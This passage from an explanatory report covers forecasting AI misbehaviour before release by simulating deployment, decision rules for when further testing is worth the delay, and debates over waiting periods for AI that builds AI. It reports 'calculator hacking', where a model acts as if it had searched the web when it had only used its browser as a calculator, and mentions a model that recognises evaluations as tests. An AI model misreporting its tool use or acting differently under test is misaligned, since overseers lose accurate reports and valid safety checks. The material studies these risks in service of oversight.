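4. Treat the resulting rates as forecasts, and compare them with the rates in real use after release.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It compared the method with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had led models to misbehave, and with a forecast that nothing would change.

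| Comparison | Deployment Simulation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Direction correct, changes of at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | Challenging Prompts: 7 of 13 |
| Direction correct, all changes in the same categories | 20 of 27 | Challenging Prompts: 16 of 27 |
| Better forecast of GPT-5.4's rate | 6 of 9 categories | Challenging Prompts: 3 of 9 |
| Better forecast of GPT-5.4's rate | 11 of 20 categories | No change: 9 of 20 |

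The method is good at predicting the direction of large changes, which matters most for a release decision. It did not beat the no-change forecast overall (p = 0.66), partly because many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to those of GPT-5.2. Its advantage over Challenging Prompts was significant at the 5% level (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not count this as confirmation because they corrected errors in the data after seeing the outcomes. They also improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release, though before looking at the results used to check it.

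The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. With a limit of 10 cases per 100,000, the model would have passed the gate based on the forecast and failed it based on the real rate. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real software environments. Without those differences, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

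The simulation largely avoids the cues that reveal a test. The copy of GPT-5.2 that had recognised nearly every traditional evaluation classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations.

Agents are harder to simulate because their tools depend on files and services that change. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, another model simulated the tools' responses. At first, a judge model mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model had access to the original session, the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

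Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method with public data. With WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company now uses the method in its safety reviews alongside targeted tests and red-teaming.

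The same graders count misbehaviour before and after release, so any failure they cannot detect is missing from both the forecast and the later count, and the forecast will look accurate. User complaints, security logs and human review of a random sample can provide a separate check.

The study's claim about new kinds of misbehaviour similarly assumes that the audit always notices a type that appears at least ten times in the sample. The researchers wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of up to ten new types, which allows 0.5% for each. In a sample of about 700,000 replies, a type that occurs in 0.003% of them appears about 20 times on average and has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The only evidence for the assumption is one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking, which the audit would have found before GPT-5.1's release.

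Even large simulations can miss very rare failures. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting the estimate for this oversampling. But old conversations may never trigger a failure that depends on a new tool or ability.

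## When more evidence is worth the delay

The SPRT takes the tolerated error rates as given, so it cannot show whether a lower miss rate is worth another month of testing. To decide that, a developer has to express the losses from a miss, a false alarm and a delay in the same units. It can then calculate the value of information, which is the amount by which waiting for further evidence is expected to reduce the loss from misses and false alarms. The developer should keep testing as long as the evidence still to come is expected to reduce that loss by more than the loss from the delay.

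The main drawback of gathering more evidence is usually the delay. Users go without a useful product, revenue arrives later, and a rival may take the lead. If the new model is safer than the one it replaces, people also keep using the less safe one for longer.

### One test with stipulated losses

Suppose a developer thinks a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 100, withholding a safe one a loss of 20, and each week of delay a loss of 1. With no further evidence, the developer should release the model, because releasing it has an expected loss of 10% × 100 = 10 and withholding it has an expected loss of 90% × 20 = 18.

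Now suppose the developer can run a test with a 10% miss rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. If it follows the result, the expected losses are

misses: 10% × 10% × 100 = 1

false alarms: 90% × 5% × 20 = 0.9

The test cuts the expected loss from 10 to 1.9, so it is worth running if the delay causes a loss of no more than 8.1, which corresponds to about eight weeks. A perfect test would cut the expected loss by the full 10.

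If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 1.2%. A second, identical and independent test would then be worth only about 0.05, or less than nine hours of delay. The model would fail this test about 6% of the time, and more than four in five of those failures would be false alarms. With these losses, withholding is better than releasing only if the chance of danger is above 16.7%. After one pass and one fail, the chance is 17.4%, so withholding would be only slightly better than releasing.

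If the model fails the first test, the chance that it is dangerous rises to 67%. One more identical test is then worth nothing, because even a pass would only lower the chance to 17.4%, and the developer would still withhold the model. Evidence has value only if it could change the decision, so there is also no point in waiting for a test that cannot detect the failure in question.

The value of the test also depends on the initial chance of danger.

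| Chance of danger before the test | Best decision without the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release | 0 |
| 2% | Release | 0.8 |
| 5% | Release | 3.6 |
| 10% | Release | 8.1 |
| 16.7% | Either | 14.2 |
| 30% | Withhold | 10.3 |
| 50% | Withhold | 4.5 |
| 70% | Withhold | 0 |

The initial chance is a judgement, and developers may disagree about it, but often they don't need to agree. If the test takes two weeks, it is worth the delay for any initial chance between about 3% and 59%.

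The low value of the second test depends heavily on the assumed losses. If releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the first test is worth 7.1, and a second test after a pass is worth 9.4. A better second test can also be worth running when repeating the first is not. With the original losses, lowering the second test's false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise its value after a pass about sixteenfold, to 0.84.

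### Working backwards from the deadline

Comparing only the next test with its cost can make a developer stop too early. After the fail in the example, one more test is worthless, but two more are not. Suppose each test takes a week and the developer will release the model only if it passes both. A safe model does so 90% of the time and a dangerous one 1% of the time. This plan reduces the expected loss from 6.7 to 2.7, including the cost of the extra testing. (It differs from retesting until the model passes, because the original fail still counts.)

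The developer therefore has to take into account every test it could still run. Backward induction does this by starting at the end:

1. At the deadline, no more tests are possible. For every possible chance of danger, choose whichever of release and withholding has the lower expected loss.
2. Go back one test. For every possible chance of danger, compare deciding now with paying for the test and then deciding as in step 1.
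3. Go back another test and make the same comparison, using the results of step 2. Repeat until the first test.

Wald treated sequential testing as a problem of minimising expected loss, and Kenneth Arrow, David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick set out the backward method in 1949. The table applies this method to the example. Between the two bounds, the developer should run another test.

| Tests still possible | Release if the chance of danger is below | Withhold if it is above |
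|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 92% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 88% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 62% |
| 0 | 16.7% | 16.7% |

A developer that starts with a 10% chance that its model is dangerous, and has three tests available, should run the first. If the model passes, the chance of danger falls to 1.2% and the developer should release it. If the model fails, the chance rises to 67%. The developer should then keep testing, because with two tests left it should withhold the model only above 88%. If only one test were left, that limit would be 62%, and the developer should withhold the model.

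The best rule always consists of two bounds like these. If the developer is almost certain that the model is safe, or almost certain that it is dangerous, it is better to decide at once because a test can't help enough to justify running it. The range in which release is best also has no gaps. Suppose release is best at a 1% chance of danger and at a 3% chance. A developer at 2% is in the same position as one that knows a fair coin toss has set the chance at either 1% or 3% but hasn't seen the result. That developer would release the model if it saw either result, and not seeing the result cannot make testing more attractive, so release is also best at 2%. The same argument applies to withholding.

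The bounds move closer together near the deadline because fewer tests remain to correct or confirm a surprising result. They also move closer together if the loss from further delay grows over time, for example as a rival's launch approaches. With no deadline and a constant loss per test, only the chance of danger changes from one result to the next. The bounds therefore stay fixed, and the rule is an SPRT. Its error rates follow from the losses instead of being chosen separately.

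### Decisions that cannot be reversed

Waiting is worth more when one choice is permanent. In 1974, Arrow and the economist Anthony Fisher, and independently the French economist Claude Henry, analysed decisions such as whether to build on a natural area. A government that preserves the land can still build on it later, but it cannot restore the land after building. If it compares only the expected benefits of building now and never building, it will build too often, because it ignores what it could learn by waiting. The extra benefit of keeping both choices open is called option value.

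Publishing a model's weights is a similar decision. Suppose the developer in the example will know by the end of the month whether the model is dangerous, and a month's delay adds a loss of 4. Publishing now has an expected loss of 10 and never publishing has a loss of 18, so a developer that considers only those two choices will publish. Waiting a month and publishing only if the model is safe has an expected loss of 4, so the option to wait reduces the expected loss by 6.

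This reasoning assumes that evidence arrives whether or not anyone uses the model. Some evidence comes only from use, in which case a limited release may be better than waiting. The table compares four choices, assuming that a dangerous model does half its harm in the first month and that the developer can withdraw a hosted model at the end of that month.

| Choice now | Expected loss if the evidence arrives anyway | Expected loss if the evidence comes only from use |
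|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | 10 | 10 |
| Wait a month, then decide whether to publish | 4 | 14 |
| Host the model for all users | 5 | 5 |
| Host the model for 1% of users | 4.0 | 4.0 |

If evidence comes only from use, waiting a month leaves the developer with the same decision and a loss of 4 from the delay. Hosting the model for 1% of users does almost no harm and still produces the evidence, but it delays the model for the other 99%. If only a tenth of the harm came in the first month, hosting the model for everyone would have an expected loss of 1 and would be the best choice. The last row also assumes that 1% of users is enough to reveal the danger, which is not true of very rare failures.

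In a plan for aligning advanced models, researchers at Anthropic would repeatedly test and correct a system, then begin to roll it out for both internal research and outside use, with substantial monitoring as a further check. CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* notes that dangerous capabilities may appear only in real use, but concludes that regulation should begin before a model is developed. Which approach is right depends on how much damage the model could do before anyone noticed. Monitored use works well for finding problems such as deleted files, but it is a very bad way to learn whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon.

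Using a model internally while waiting for more evidence is also risky. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that internal use can carry unacceptable risks of misuse or misalignment, and that merely storing a powerful model's weights exposes them to theft. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against holding back public release without also delaying development and internal use. If the main danger comes from what a model does inside the company, a delay before public release comes too late to prevent it.

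### Waiting periods for AI that builds AI

Developers worry more about having a model help build its successors than about any other internal use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laws to slow this process. He proposed, among other measures, a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially.

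Anthropic is trying a shorter version on its own. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company can still use the model for safety and security work during that time, and that Amodei calls such steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

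Amodei wants a waiting period only partly to gather evidence. He compares it to "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". In the worked example, delay is a drawback the developer accepts in order to learn something, but here slower progress is itself a benefit because it gives people more time to prepare for very powerful AI. A waiting period could therefore be worthwhile even if the developer learned nothing from the tests run during it.

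*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how long the proposals would delay superintelligence, using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies how fast AI could improve. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay is more than twice as long as the wait because each new model arrives later and so starts contributing to research later. It stays well short of many times the wait because research continues in the meantime with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Amodei had argued in an earlier essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would not provide that much time.

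Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project made similar estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). They are medians, each with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 days (Lifland: 60 to 90) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |
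| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

The two sets of figures agree, but this is weak confirmation because both come from the same group's modelling. Lifland also generously assumed that the 60-to-90-day wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement. A company that could avoid the wait by presenting an improved model as a minor update would be delayed less.

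*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) describes two of the underlying model's strong assumptions about how AI research works. The first is that computing power grows by about 180% a year, regardless of how fast AI progresses. The second is that the AI's research taste, its judgement about which experiments are worth running, improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. Bodkin built a variant that splits research taste into judging whether a small-scale result will hold at large scale and judging whether a measured gain has any real value. In this variant, AI surpasses top experts in June 2027 if both skills improve at the original rate. If judgement about real value improves by only half a standard deviation a year, because it is harder to train, the date moves to February 2029.

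One assumption changes the forecast by 20 months, far longer than any of the proposed waits. This does not mean the estimated delays are off by 20 months, since each delay is the difference between two runs of the same model. But if progress depends less on AI research assistants than the model assumes, keeping the newest assistant out of research for 60 days would also delay progress less.

### The delay to Anthropic's next training run

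Amodei's essay also announced that Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wants the time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment. It is also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to other work, including alignment. Amodei said no particular incident prompted the delay.

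Some coverage incorrectly described the training delay as a six-week delay to a release, including the page summary of Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Eadicicco reported a separate pause in general releases, which has no fixed length. According to Parekh, it lasts until the misuse classifiers improve. The headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, fits that pause but not the training delay.

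Lifland estimates the training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland considers this a slight underestimate but still thinks the 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic maintained it.

The value of the training delay depends mainly on whether it makes the next model safer. In the worked example, suppose extra safety work lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 5%. This reduces the expected loss by 5 without a release test, but by only 0.45 with one, because the test would have caught most dangerous models anyway. Safety work is therefore more valuable when the test is weaker. Better security is worth having with or without a test, because a release test doesn't stop anyone from stealing the weights.

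### Too short, or too costly in a race?

Critics who want much slower progress consider these waits far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström calculates that 14-day waits over six generations of models would delay progress by only 84 days, even if it stopped completely during them. Gould and Bostock's lower figure of 37 days allows for research that continues with older models.

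Lifland calls the 60-to-90-day period a good first step but wants a longer one, because making the risk from superintelligence very small would take many years of slowdown. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026), also writing for the AI Futures Project, suggests a stopgap of barring companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research. The first option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* goes further, temporarily pausing all improvements to frontier capabilities, including those of models that companies use only internally.

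*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that nobody knows in advance when extra caution will matter most, and that stopping too soon prevents people from finding out. It favours limits that a regulator can tighten or loosen, such as a cap on development that rises at an adjustable rate. In terms of the stopping problem, a pause keeps options open only if people will learn something useful during it.

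The opposite objection is that even a short delay is a serious disadvantage in a race. Amodei rejects a full stop partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial", because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he also puts the US lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If Chinese developers kept up their present pace, a delay of 126 days would use up about a third to two-thirds of that lead.

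Westover disputes that premise, arguing that much Chinese progress comes from following American work. A slower American frontier would therefore also slow Chinese developers, which makes the lead worth more than it seems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Lifland, however, argues that if safety requires years, no existing lead is long enough, and only an international agreement would provide the time.

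Competition also changes a developer's own calculation. Suppose a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, which would cause 60 of the 100 in harm whatever the developer does. The developer's release then adds only 40, and the test before release is worth 2.7 instead of 8.1. A developer that reasons this way will test less. If its rival reasons the same way, both will test less, each treating the harm from the other's release as unavoidable even though the other could have prevented it.

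A legal waiting period for every company avoids this problem among the companies it covers. Häggström objects to waiting for such a law and thinks Anthropic should adopt the longer period itself. Anthropic would lose some of its lead without stopping its rivals, but Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world has a duty to delay that outcome whatever others do. The disagreement is partly about ethics and partly about the size of the risk, since a large enough loss outweighs almost any disadvantage of delay.

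### A fixed date or a standard of evidence

A waiting period can end after a fixed time or when the evidence is good enough. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) argues for a fixed minimum. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the new model's exact weights, and would then have to wait before using the model internally for anything but safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because more capable models may have problems that take longer to find, such as those that involve long tasks, memory or large groups of agents.

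The developer could continue training during the wait because, annawang argues, having to pause would give it a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named version for a specific incident, for example if a harmful model were already causing damage and a corrected one could counter it.

An auditor can check a date without deciding whether the evidence is convincing, but a date is a crude stopping rule. The table compares four rules in the worked example, with one test a week for up to three weeks. The expected losses include a loss of 1 for each week of delay.

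| Rule | Average wait | Loss from wrong decisions | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 0 weeks | 10 | 10 |
| Wait three weeks, then release whatever the results | 3 weeks | 10 | 13 |
| Wait three weeks, then decide on all the results | 3 weeks | 0.4 | 3.4 |
| Stop when the evidence suffices, within three weeks | 1.2 weeks | 1.2 | 2.4 |

If the developer will release the model whatever the results, waiting only adds to the loss, unless slower progress is itself the aim. If the results can change the decision, even a fixed wait removes most of the loss. The evidence-based rule does better still, because most models pass the first test and need no more. It leads to more wrong decisions than the full three weeks of testing, but with these losses the time saved outweighs the extra errors. If each week of delay added only 0.1 to the loss, the full three weeks would have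 a total loss of 0.7 and would be easy to justify.

The last row assumes that the developer reads the results honestly. Westover's main objection to evidence-based waits is that developers probably won't. Nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so the decision will rest on disputed judgements made under pressure to continue. Auditors may approve dangerous models, and the process will make those models look safe. In the example, a team that overrules half of all failing results halves the value of a single test, from 8.1 to about 4.

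Westover also says that stopping only when the evidence shows danger is like driving towards a cliff and braking at the edge. Even with perfect tests, a company may need time to slow down, and its security may be too weak to protect what it has already built. But Westover concedes that an evidence-based wait could also last too long, which might delay the benefits of AI or let an adversary get ahead.

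The two kinds of wait can be combined. A minimum period gives testers time that the developer cannot negotiate away, and after that the wait can end only when the evidence meets a set standard. Rules for outside testing already include something like this minimum. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU's code of practice, which describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. A 14-day wait contains only ten business days. METR had access to GPT-5 for about four weeks before OpenAI released it in August 2025, and spent three of those weeks on active testing.

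Anthropic's training delay also combines a date with a condition. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying it could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Such a condition is harder to relax under pressure if the company names the tests and required results before the date arrives, and lets someone outside the company check them.
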